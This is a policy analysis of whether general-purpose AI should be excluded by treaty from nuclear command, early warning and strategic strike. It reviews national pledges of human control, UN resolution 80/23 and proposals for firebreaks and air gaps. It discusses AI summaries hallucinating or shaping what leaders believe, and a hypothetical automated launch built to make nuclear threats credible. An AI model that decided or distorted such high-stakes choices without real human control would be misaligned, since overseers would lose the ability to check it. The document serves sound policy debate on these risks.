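# Keeping General-Purpose AI out of Nuclear Command and Strategic Strike by International Agreement

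## How nuclear command works and where AI could enter it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that warn a state of attack, help its leader decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and carry the order to the forces. In the United States, the equipment includes radars, satellites, aircraft, command posts and radio links, much of it dating from the Cold War. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (Fink, 2025) gives an estimated total of 204 separate systems and a projected cost of $154 billion to sustain and modernise them from 2025 to 2034.

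That modernisation creates an opportunity to add artificial intelligence (AI) to nuclear command systems. The Pentagon has to replace old hardware and software anyway, and Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) report in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that General Anthony Cotton, who commanded US nuclear forces in 2025, told Congress that AI would be "central" to the work. Several nuclear-armed governments have promised that humans will decide on any use of nuclear weapons, but no treaty specifies which AI may be used in the systems that inform and carry out that decision.

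Under one proposal, states would agree not to use general-purpose AI in a strategic core made up of nuclear command, early warning (the satellites, radars and processing that detect and assess a missile attack) and strategic strike (the planning, targeting and delivery of nuclear weapons). General-purpose AI means models that learn from broad data, take open-ended input and do many kinds of task. Bounded systems, which have one specified job and behaviour that engineers can test across its whole range, could stay in use elsewhere. Judging the proposal requires knowing what happens between a sensor's first signal and a launch, and which parts of that sequence already rely partly on software.

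### Always and never

The US Department of Defense requires NC3 to ensure that forces carry out an authorised order, including an order to stop, and that nobody can use a weapon by accident or without authority. Specialists call these requirements "always" and "never", because the weapons must always work when the leader orders their use and never otherwise.

The two demands conflict. A code lock on a warhead guards against a rogue crew, but it can also fail, and an enemy might prevent a launch by killing the people who hold the code. Giving more officers the power to launch makes that harder for an enemy but increases the risk of an unauthorised launch. Warning systems involve a similar trade-off, because an alarm set never to miss an attack will sometimes go off when there is none. The Nautilus Institute (2026) summarised a redacted instruction on missile warning from US Strategic Command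 (STRATCOM), which is in charge of US nuclear forces. For regional warning, the doctrine accepts possible false warnings in return for more time to alert.

A false warning is more dangerous if the state plans to launch on warning, which means firing on sensor evidence of an incoming attack before any warhead has landed. This policy appeals most to states with missiles in fixed silos, since the enemy knows where the silos are. The alternative is to absorb the attack and answer with a second-strike force, meaning weapons that would survive it, usually because they are on submarines at sea or on launchers that move by road. The less a leader trusts the second-strike force, the more reason they have to act on the first alarm instead of waiting for better information.

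AI can therefore affect nuclear decisions without being used in a command post. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Saalman (2026) recounts a 2018 argument by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University. They wrote that AI can be destabilising even if it does not destroy a country's retaliatory force. If AI-driven reconnaissance could find and track mobile launchers, that alone would weaken the credibility of retaliation and add to the pressure to strike first. Chen and Zhu also pointed to remedies that a country can adopt on its own, such as hardening silos to withstand a first strike.

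### Three kinds of software

People use "AI" for at least three kinds of program, and the proposal treats them differently.

A rule-based program follows instructions written by its programmers. For example, it might report a missile launch if an infrared signal has a specified brightness and the track has a specified shape. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can read the rules. Missile-warning systems already rely on such software to identify launches and trajectories and pass them to human operators to validate, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025).

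Engineers build a trained narrow model by showing a program many labelled examples, such as radar tracks, instead of writing rules for it. The program adjusts its internal numbers until it labels the examples correctly. It can pick out patterns too complicated to write down as rules, but it does only the job it learned and may fail on inputs unlike its examples. Mishra and Reiner group rule-based programs and trained models together as "narrow AI". This hides a difference that matters for testing, because an engineer can inspect rules line by line but can't inspect a large neural network that way.

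A general-purpose model, such as a large language model or an agent built on one, accepts almost any input. The same model could summarise an intercepted message, describe a satellite photograph, write code and draft a list of military options. Staff officers want it because no one can list its possible inputs in advance, and some people want it kept out of nuclear command for the same reason.

### From sensor to crew

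American missile detection relies first on satellites, as the Nautilus Institute notes. Infrared sensors in orbit pick up the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars then track the missile. Software has to sort these signals into missiles, space launches and everything else. A trained model could do some of the sorting now done by fixed rules. Saltini and colleagues expect AI at this stage to cut false positives, speed up confirmation and help tell real warheads from decoys, though they infer this from planning documents, not test results. Nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so developers would have to train such a model on missile tests and simulations.

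The next step is assessment. A US system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment combines the sensor data to judge whether an attack on North America, or on US assets or allies, is under way. Under a rule the military calls dual phenomenology, the judgement draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, because a fault that affects one is unlikely to affect the other. AI could combine these feeds with intelligence reports and news of enemy troop movements, and attach a level of confidence to the result. This could also weaken the safeguard, because if a single model interprets both the radar and the infrared data and produces one answer, an error in the model affects both, and the two sources are no longer fully independent.

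According to the Congressional Research Service, if the assessment points to an attack, or even just an anomaly, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense and senior officers. John Harvey, a former Pentagon nuclear official, says the conference is meant to convey the information needed to assess the attack and decide on a timely response. This is the natural place for a language model because so much of the work is summarising, comparing and drafting. A model could condense hours of reports into a page, estimate how an opponent would react to each response, or draft the options. Saltini and colleagues add what they call adaptive targeting, in which software reorders the target list as warning data and analysis come in.

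In the United States, only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), military advisers may advise the president, but they must then transmit and implement the order. Nobody in the US government proposes to give this decision to a machine.

Once the president has decided to launch, the crews who carry out the order must be able to verify it. The president confirms his identity with a code, and a command centre sends an emergency action message, which crews check against codes they already hold. An enemy may be jamming radio links and destroying satellites at the time, so the United States maintains several routes for the message, including hardened satellites and aircraft that relay orders to submarines. AI could find a working path through a damaged network faster than an operator can. It could also monitor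 the network for intruders, as trained models already commonly do in civilian networks. Both tasks are closer to the launch order than drafting a summary is, but they involve far less judgement about whether to launch.

Last, crews in bombers, submarines and missile silos carry out the order. At this stage, AI could predict which parts are about to fail or help guide a weapon in flight. Command continues after the first launch. The final function on Harvey's list is enduring control of the surviving forces, and leaders need working communications to stop a nuclear war as much as to fight one. Software that tracks which units still exist and what they could hit would shape these later decisions.

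AI can shape a launch decision even when it only assists and a human decides, because the output of each stage is the input of the next. Suppose a trained model labels an ambiguous track as a missile with 90 per cent confidence. A fusion tool combines that label with reports of enemy submarines leaving port and raises the overall estimate. A language model summarises the result in a short brief but omits that the radar has not yet confirmed the track. Another tool drafts three responses, all of them strikes. The president chooses freely among the three, but software has already determined most of what the president knows and can consider.

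In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball writes that commanders under pressure may receive machine-made lists of options that leave out the more creative ones, and that people under stress are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People also distort information on its way up, since staff officers have always chosen what goes into the brief. The difference is that a president can question an officer about what he left out and has some sense of how far to trust him.

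Other nuclear-armed states arrange the chain differently. Saltini and colleagues describe Russia's system as resembling the American one: vast, decades old and under a single decision-maker. They describe China's as simpler, with less Cold War equipment to work around, so new technology is quicker to install. Saalman writes that Chinese launch orders would most likely pass from the Central Military Commission straight to the missile units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns. In India, only a Political Council chaired by the prime minister can authorise nuclear use. Pakistan's National Command Authority is also under its prime minister. An agreement would have to make sense for all of these arrangements, but most published detail concerns only one of them.

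Most American NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, an overlap that analysts call entanglement. The same satellite may warn of both nuclear and conventional missiles, and the same command post may direct both nuclear and conventional operations. So a tool that a military installs for conventional operations can end up handling nuclear information without anyone having decided that it should.

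### What is publicly known of present use

The best-documented American example is Pathfinder, a tool at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack on North America. Mishra and Reiner, relying on press reporting from 2021, say that it combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture, and that operators previously had to work with separate systems. They classify the AI added to NC3 so far as narrow, used for tasks such as monitoring, translation and predicting when equipment will need repair.

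Two months earlier the same two authors, writing with Saltini, had called it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI was already under way, but their evidence is weaker than that. They cite OpenAI's agreement to let researchers at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories use its reasoning models, and classified work in which Anthropic and the US Department of Energy tested a Claude model on nuclear matters. Those laboratories design and maintain warheads but do not run warning or command, and testing what a model knows about nuclear weapons is very different from installing it in a command post.

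The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear AI "is clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though some work continues on the cybersecurity of NC3. They said the department is focusing on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Entanglement makes this less reassuring, because planning and intelligence tools are the kind most likely to spread to a headquarters shared by conventional and nuclear forces. Saalman notes that in December 2024 the Pentagon announced pilots of generative AI across 15 uses, from command and control and decision support to software development, though none was a nuclear programme by name.

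The evidence on China consists mainly of contracts and technical papers. Saalman lists a 2020 order from a Chinese military unit for an AI-based platform to warn of cyber threats, work at an air force academy on predicting the course of hypersonic missiles, and a state missile company's research since 2015 on combining data from several radars. She also names bombers and missiles that "may" contain AI or could benefit from it. These examples show that China's military is buying AI and is interested in early warning, but they do not show AI in the chain that would carry a launch order.

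There is even less information about Russia. Kimball writes that the Russian military, like the American and Chinese militaries, is racing to bring AI into nuclear command, but he gives no Russian example. People usually mention Perimeter, a Soviet system designed for retaliation if the leadership is dead, but it is much older than today's AI.

Secrecy explains much of this. Pranay Vaddi, who oversaw arms control on the US National Security Council, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that how each country brings AI into its military is "obviously a well-kept secret". No public record places a general-purpose model in the warning or launch chain of any of the three countries, but because of this secrecy, that is weak evidence that none is there, including in the United States. American officials have openly said they want more AI there.

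### The legal position

No treaty governs AI in nuclear command. The Arms Control Association finds growing international agreement that machines must not replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch, but no agreed definitions and no way of holding a state to account. The US Congress stated in its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, the checking of messages from command authorities, or the principle that carrying out a president's order requires positive human action. Fink describes the passage as a policy statement, and its wording would allow a language model to draft options or summarise warning data.

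Older arms control agreements now offer little to build on. New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each, had no rule on AI or command software, but it provided for inspections and regular data exchanges that gave each side some practice in checking the other's nuclear forces. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The two largest nuclear powers were left with no treaty limit on their long-range forces and no standing inspection system to which they could add a rule about AI.

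## The view that a pledge of human control is enough

Most nuclear-armed governments hold that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and that each state is free to choose how it builds the systems around that decision. If they are right, a treaty keeping general-purpose AI out of the strategic core is unnecessary.

Britain has put the position most plainly. In its defence AI strategy of June 2022, it promised to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", but did not give up any use of AI. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made similar pledges, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026. They are the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) (the United States,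 Russia, China, France and Britain), plus India and Pakistan. The factsheet lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea.

### The case for the pledge

A pledge of human control fits in one sentence, and two leaders can agree on it at a summit without years of negotiation over definitions. In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised Congress and the president, recommended that key states affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Less than four years later the presidents of the United States and China made a similar joint statement.

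The pledge also doesn't require states to give up any military capability they are known to want, since no government has announced a plan to let a machine decide on nuclear war. Arms control talks usually stall over such concessions. Critics count the absence of concessions against the pledge, but its defenders can answer that states are most likely to keep a rule in a crisis if breaking it would gain them nothing. For some states, the pledge only describes what they already do. In *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, write that political leaders control India's weapons so firmly that there is little sign of a shift towards automation in its NC3 in the short to medium term.

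A pledge also doesn't require governments to reveal secret systems, because it relies only on their word. Someone would have to check compliance with a ban on a type of software, and few governments would let foreign inspectors near their nuclear command networks.

Rivals have also accepted the pledge. India and Pakistan, which went through a four-day military crisis in 2025, both endorse human control, as do the United States, China and Russia, each in its own words. The American pledge has survived a change of government. In 2025 the Trump administration reversed the American position on a broader UN text about military AI, but in May 2026 it repeated the nuclear pledge it had inherited from President Biden.

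The pledge rules out a system that could launch on an AI's judgement alone. A state that built one would be breaking a public promise, and other governments could hold that against it if they found out. It is harder to say how much else the pledge rules out, because that depends on the wording.

### How the promises differ

In August 2022 France, Britain and the United States made one of the oldest pledges of human control, and the broadest from any nuclear-armed government. In a joint working paper for that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), they committed themselves to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. On an ordinary reading, informing the decision includes detecting a missile, assessing the attack and presenting the options, while executing it includes passing the order to the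 crews. The pledge therefore covers every step from detection to launch, provided the step is "critical".

The United States has since restated the pledge twice, with changes. Biden's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, a periodic statement of US nuclear policy, replaced "human control and involvement" with a human "in the loop" and specified that the president's decisions include ending nuclear use as well as starting it. In its report to the 2026 NPT Review Conference, the Trump administration promised a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing those decisions, but left out the reference to critical actions. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation of the same policy, and that may be all it is. But without the word "critical", the promise might cover every step that informs the president, however minor, or it might require only one human somewhere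 in the process, whereas the older text required human control of each critical action.

The phrase "in the loop" doesn't settle what human control requires, because the Pentagon defined it in 2012 for weapons. A human is in the loop if the weapon needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets. A human is "on the loop" if the weapon can act by itself but an operator can step in and stop it. These definitions work for a missile battery, but a program that summarises warning data selects no targets, so it is unclear whether the human in its loop has to write the summary, check it against the raw data, or just read it.

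Biden and China's President Xi Jinping used narrower words on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not mention informing or executing that decision. Their statement is still the only joint commitment on nuclear weapons between two rival nuclear powers on the Arms Control Association's list. The others are national statements, texts among allies, and a 2024 summit document on military AI. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the summit document, which repeated the 2022 phrase.

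China's own policy paper of November 2025 uses different terms, calling for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons systems to stay under human control to prevent unauthorised actions. This addresses the "never" half of nuclear command, the risk that a weapon goes off without an order, but not the risk that a leader gives a genuine order based on bad information.

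American law leaves the same gap. Section 1638 of the fiscal year 2025 defence authorisation act calls for positive human action only after the president has decided. The promise to keep humans involved in informing the president is executive policy, which a later president could change without Congress.

Russia has mostly taken its own approach. In its report to the 2026 NPT Review Conference, it said that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders. This wording is very broad and doesn't specify what the humans must do. In an earlier submission to the UN, Russia accepted human control as an important constraint on weapons that use AI, but objected to putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does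 not clearly define them.

Pakistan said it supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use and urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse the principle.

In February 2026 India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". On 19 October Manish Tewari, a member of parliament, spoke for India in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. He said that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that India espouses the principle that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", as News India Times (2026) reported. The February statement could cover decisions about alert levels or moving warheads, whereas the October one covers only use. The wording also changed from "will" to "should". These differences may only mean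 that different officials drafted the two speeches. But in the October speech India also declared itself ready to put its policy of never using nuclear weapons first into a multilateral legal agreement, while on AI it offered only a principle.

### The vote at the United Nations

Mexico, which has no nuclear weapons, made the first attempt to turn these separate promises into a common text. It began consultations in July 2025 and introduced its draft on 30 October. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico's delegate assured the others that the text would create no new mechanism or process and would not affect the budget. The final version, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is usually known as resolution 80/23 and is not legally binding.

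In the resolution, the Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice and rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. States may tell others about these measures voluntarily, "without prejudice to national security". The Assembly assumed that AI would be used in nuclear command and asked for humans to oversee it, rather than for a ban. The preamble quotes the Biden-Xi sentence and the French-British phrase, and encourages other states to make similar declarations.

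The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. The United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. The other three votes against came from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

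Their reasons differed. France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, said in its *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and in the next sentence repeated the three governments' 2022 pledge. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. They describe China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan complained that the text was too narrow because it ignored risks from AI outside nuclear command. It also said that the drafters had overlooked differences in how nuclear states run these systems and how much they disclose about them. Mennesson and Harjani give no reason for India's abstention.

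The complaint about benefits has some substance, because the resolution mentions how AI could help disarmament, such as by helping to verify it, but not how it could help with warning or command. Japan abstained over the balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but told the committee that the text could have better highlighted how AI might help reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

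Even so, the votes give some reason to doubt that a pledge is enough. If everyone accepts human control and loses nothing by it, governments should find it easy to vote for a non-binding text that calls for it. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear powers were guarding against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. The text also went further than most of the pledges. Biden and Xi promised human control of one decision, while the Assembly asked for human control of whole systems and for published policies on how it works. A government can't explain how its officers oversee the AI in a warning network without revealing something about what AI the network contains. This may be why France, Britain and the United States voted as they did, although they did not give it as their reason. It would fit with the appeal of the pledge, which is that it requires no disclosure.

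On the same day, the Assembly passed a companion resolution on military AI in general by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed it, but France and Britain neither opposed it nor abstained. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation as saying that the new text risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) reports that the delegation also called any attempt to settle AI's future through the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty". So the American objection extends to UN rules on AI as such, while France and Britain objected only to the text on nuclear command. A treaty that gave due weight to the benefits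 of AI might therefore win French and British support but still be rejected by the United States.

Some supporters found the nuclear text too weak. Mexico had made concessions to seek agreement, but no nuclear-armed state voted for the text. Egypt voted for it but regretted that Mexico had given up much of its ambition, only for the nuclear-weapon states to "turn their back" anyway.

There was little visible progress in 2026. The companion resolution led to the first UN-sponsored meeting on military AI, an informal exchange in Geneva from 15 to 17 June (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). Resolution 80/23 put nuclear command on the provisional agenda for the Assembly's autumn session, where Tewari spoke. It is unclear whether the First Committee has voted on a second text.

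The NPT Review Conference was the other obvious place to combine the national promises. It ran from 27 April to 22 May 2026, according to *NPT News in Review* (2026), a bulletin from the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The United States, Russia and France all included statements on human control in their national reports. But the conference ended without consensus, as Jiji Press (2026) reported, so it produced no agreed final document that could have set a common wording. In July the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to implement or enforce the principle.

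### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The principle came up again on 19 November 2026, when President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a shorter version from the same interview: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

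China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a different account. It reported that Xi told Trump their countries should cooperate to head off the security risks of AI and keep it "under human control", according to Rediff (2026). Bessent described an agreement already reached about military decisions, whereas in the words Rediff quotes, Xi proposed cooperation on AI in general and did not mention the military. The two accounts are compatible, since Xi could have made the proposal and Trump could have agreed to a more specific version of it. But neither news report quotes a joint text, and the words quoted in the two accounts do not mention nuclear weapons.

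If Bessent's version is accurate, the understanding is wider than the 2024 one because it covers conventional operations, which matters when the same headquarters and satellites serve both conventional and nuclear forces. But it is weaker because someone can be involved in a decision without controlling it, as when an officer passes on an AI's instruction. The word "major" is also open to dispute. A cyber operation that disables an enemy's warning satellite might count as minor to the attacker but as the start of a nuclear attack to the target.

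Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead over China. His remarks illustrate the attraction of a pledge, which the two governments could agree on without either slowing its AI programme.

### What "the decision to use" leaves open

Suppose the US military installs a language model that reads warning reports and drafts the president's options. An officer looks over the draft before it goes to the president, who then decides. The table shows how far the main commitments would apply to that model.

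| Commitment | What it places under human control | Does it cover the drafting model? |
|---|---|---|
| France, Britain and the United States, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Yes, if drafting options counts as critical |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US Congress, fiscal year 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision | No |
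| General Assembly, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes, as part of the system |
| United States, 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decision | Yes, though one human in the process might be enough |
| India, October 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Trump and Xi in Bessent's account, 2026 | Military decisions that AI makes, and major operations | Probably not, since the president decides |

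None of these commitments would keep the model out of nuclear command. Under the broader texts, having an officer look over the model's draft is probably enough to meet the requirement. The narrower texts don't require even that, because the president still makes "the decision" even if software has chosen which facts and options he sees.

The 2022 phrase is clearly better on this point because it also covers the information a leader receives, and a leader's control can be hollow if nobody controls that information. Under that wording a government would at least have to ask, for each tool, whether it performs a critical action and who is in charge of it. But each government answers these questions for itself, and could decide that a summary is merely a convenience because the president can always ask for the full reports, even if there is no time to read them. The word "involvement" also sets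 no standard for how much the human has to check, so an officer influenced by automation bias could approve a draft without noticing what is missing.

Resolution 80/23 has a similar problem. In the preamble, the Assembly expressed concern about "induced distortions in decision-making environments" and about AI hallucinations, meaning fluent but false output. Both are faults in the information that reaches a decision-maker, so the Assembly's remedy, human control and oversight, would help only if the overseers can spot them. The resolution sets no test for that. Even the states that voted for it may not agree on what they asked for. Zimbabwe (2025) explained its vote as a demand for "total and uncompromised human control", which is far more than oversight. Mennesson and Harjani list the definitions of "human control" and "oversight" among the questions states still have to settle.

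The largest nuclear powers are most interested in the activities that the pledges leave open. ORF reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of how American, Chinese and Russian sources discuss AI in nuclear command. American sources focus on warning, attack assessment, and decision-support technology for planning. Chinese sources list command and decision-making as major areas of interest for AI. Russian sources describe AI as already supporting day-to-day decisions and combat management, and as useful for planning retaliation. This is mainly evidence of what officials and analysts want. But if such plans go ahead, AI could spread through most of the command chain while every government keeps its promise about the final decision.

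Unlike the treaty proposal, a pledge of human control does not distinguish between kinds of software. It concerns whether a human is present, so a fixed rule that flags a bright infrared signal and a language model that writes a strategic assessment both satisfy it if someone is in charge. The treaty proposal would exclude general-purpose AI on the theory that a human can supervise some programs much better than others. If that theory is wrong, the pledge loses little by treating all software alike.

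### The governments' reply

Governments that rely on the pledge have several answers, the most important being that an AI error in a briefing does not itself launch a weapon. A president who receives a bad summary can still ask questions, talk to officers and wait. Switzerland made a related point. It voted for the resolution but abstained on one paragraph of the preamble, partly because the wording might imply that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents. It also said the paragraph mixed up general digital risks, such as malfunction and intrusion, with those specific to AI.

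This is a good answer to the fear that a single glitch will start a war. It works less well when the president's advisers depend on the same model. If the officers on the emergency call have all read the same machine-written summary, questioning them won't reveal what it left out. The answer therefore depends on keeping some advisers and some sources of information independent of the model. The 2022 phrase could support such a requirement, but it doesn't state one.

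Russia replies that if lawyers can't define "meaningful human control", a treaty that uses the phrase will produce accusations instead of restraint. This is a fair warning, and it applies to "general-purpose AI" as much as to "human control". But Russia itself accepts "human control" as a constraint, and that term is no more precise, so a short pledge based on it would avoid arguments over definitions only by letting each government use its own.

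France, Britain and the United States complained only that the resolution gave too little weight to the benefits of AI. A defender of the pledge can go further and argue that if AI makes warning more accurate, keeping it out of the strategic core might cause the accident the rule is supposed to prevent. The three governments' joint statement gives no example or evidence of a benefit, so this argument depends on the separate case that AI makes nuclear forces safer.

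Russia also argues that nuclear-armed states should talk among themselves first, since any rule would bind them and only they know what their systems contain. Those talks are not taking place, which weakens the argument as a reason to oppose the UN text.

A defender of the pledge could also say that governments started with the launch decision because it was the easiest part to agree on, and that they could extend the promise later without a treaty. Wording for the next step already exists in the broader phrase of 2022, which the United States has endorsed along with the narrow sentence of 2024. The Arms Control Association's factsheet shows China joining only the narrow sentence. The broader phrase does not forbid AI in nuclear command or call for inspections, so a Chinese refusal to adopt it would suggest that the agreement between rivals covers only the final decision.

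## The view that general-purpose AI should be excluded by treaty

Some critics of the pledge accept that humans must decide on nuclear use but also want states to agree on which software may inform the person deciding. The strictest version is a treaty that would keep general-purpose AI out of the strategic core altogether.

The retired general Jack Shanahan, first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, described the concern behind this view in *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026). He said the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" rather than from giving it direct authority over the weapons. He also distinguished nuclear command and control, the exercise of authority over the forces, from the NC3 equipment that supports it. The sentence Biden and Xi agreed on in 2024 concerns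 only that authority, while a treaty on systems would also cover the equipment.

### The case for a rule on systems

During a missile attack, an officer has only minutes to check a language model's summary of warning reports, so the officer has to know in advance where the model tends to go wrong. If a program only classifies radar tracks, engineers can test it on every kind of track they can produce and tell the crew which ones it misclassifies. They can't test a model as thoroughly if it accepts any text or image. The officer can therefore properly supervise the radar classifier but not the language model, despite being formally in charge of both.

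This argument holds only if general-purpose models are as unpredictable as their critics believe. Kimball, in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), cites Shanahan's article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) for the view that today's large language models are "too brittle, skewed, and opaque to be trusted with mission-critical tasks". Kimball adds that nuclear operations cannot tolerate such unpredictability. These are expert judgements, and the strength of the case for a ban depends on the evidence of how the models behave.

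Supporters can also argue that a ban limited to nuclear command and strategic strike would have little effect on other uses of AI. Hospitals could still use language models, and armies could still use them to plan supply convoys. Scharre and Depp's remark to War on the Rocks that nuclear AI is a lower priority at the Pentagon suggests that the United States would have to give up little that it already uses.

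There is some evidence against this. Kimball quotes the current commander of US nuclear forces, Richard Correll, as telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help analyse large streams of data. The quotation doesn't show how much of this is general-purpose AI. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, says AI can make nuclear forces more efficient through predictive maintenance and operational planning. The ban would still allow predictive maintenance, which is a bounded task, but planners are among the people most likely to want a language model. A ban will become more disruptive as headquarters come to depend on such tools, which is a reason to negotiate early.

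The third argument is that both sides gain if neither command system can launch by mistake. Limits on missiles usually require a state to give up something that would help it in a war, but a launch on a false alarm is a disaster for both countries. Russia and the United States are both safer if no American warning system can hallucinate an attack.

Even if restraint is good for a state whatever its rival does, states need a treaty because governments fear being slower than their rivals. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), written with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, describes how a side that analyses information faster has more time to make good decisions, but if both sides optimise for speed, neither has an advantage and both may end up leaving more decisions to machines. An agreement would give each side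 some reason to believe that it could slow down without falling behind.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that a state could automate a nuclear launch to make its threats more believable. Their example is Russia invading Estonia and threatening NATO countries with nuclear attack if they intervene. Such a threat normally lacks credibility because carrying it out would be suicidal, but it may be more convincing if a computer will carry it out. They tested this scenario in a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the public, and concluded that the danger is worth taking seriously. A government drawn to this strategy would gain nothing from a safer command system. It could also automate the launch with simple rule-based software, so a ban on general-purpose AI would not stop it. A treaty would therefore have to retain the pledge of human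 control alongside any rule on which systems may be used.

### What the existing proposals ask for

None of the main expert and civil-society proposals published from 2024 to 2026 names general-purpose AI as a class of software to exclude from nuclear command. Most instead propose human control, safety standards or bans on particular uses.

Kimball comes closest to this view. In his July 2026 speech near Rome, he asked for "enforceable and clear prohibitions" and said that national policies and executive orders are too easy to change. He wants nuclear-armed states to commit to human control, either in a binding agreement or through coordinated action, and to build "firebreaks" into their command systems. A firebreak is an automatic barrier that stops the system from moving towards nuclear use until a human approves. He also wants launch authority to be physically disconnected from any AI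 that assists early warning, and no AI-assisted software to be used in choosing nuclear targets.

The targeting ban covers only one function, but it would apply to narrow programs as well as language models. Outside targeting, Kimball is more permissive than the exclusion treaty, since he would let AI assist early warning if it is not connected to the launch system. He calls language models too unpredictable for nuclear operations but does not list a ban on them among his options. The Arms Control Association, which he directs, repeated the call for "ideally a binding agreement" in its September editorial and proposed technical talks on firebreaks. It is also working with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network on *Firebreaks*, a project intended to produce a list of specific options.

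Kimball was speaking at a conference of Nobel laureates, AI experts and religious leaders, whose participants then issued *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), usually called the Rome Declaration. It calls for a treaty "prohibiting the reckless integration of artificial intelligence" into nuclear command, control and launch systems. The signatories did not define "reckless", so a government could test a language model for two years, install it in a warning centre and call the integration careful. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network as saying that the declaration's practical value will depend on governments turning its principles into rules.

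The Future of Life Institute and the Strategic Foresight Group want a political declaration by the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises. Their framework came out of talks among experts from those countries between 2022 and 2024. It would allow AI in nuclear command only for decision support. A state that uses probabilistic AI to detect threats should have another source to check the results against. There should also be an air gap, meaning no data connection, between launch command and the warning and decision-support systems.

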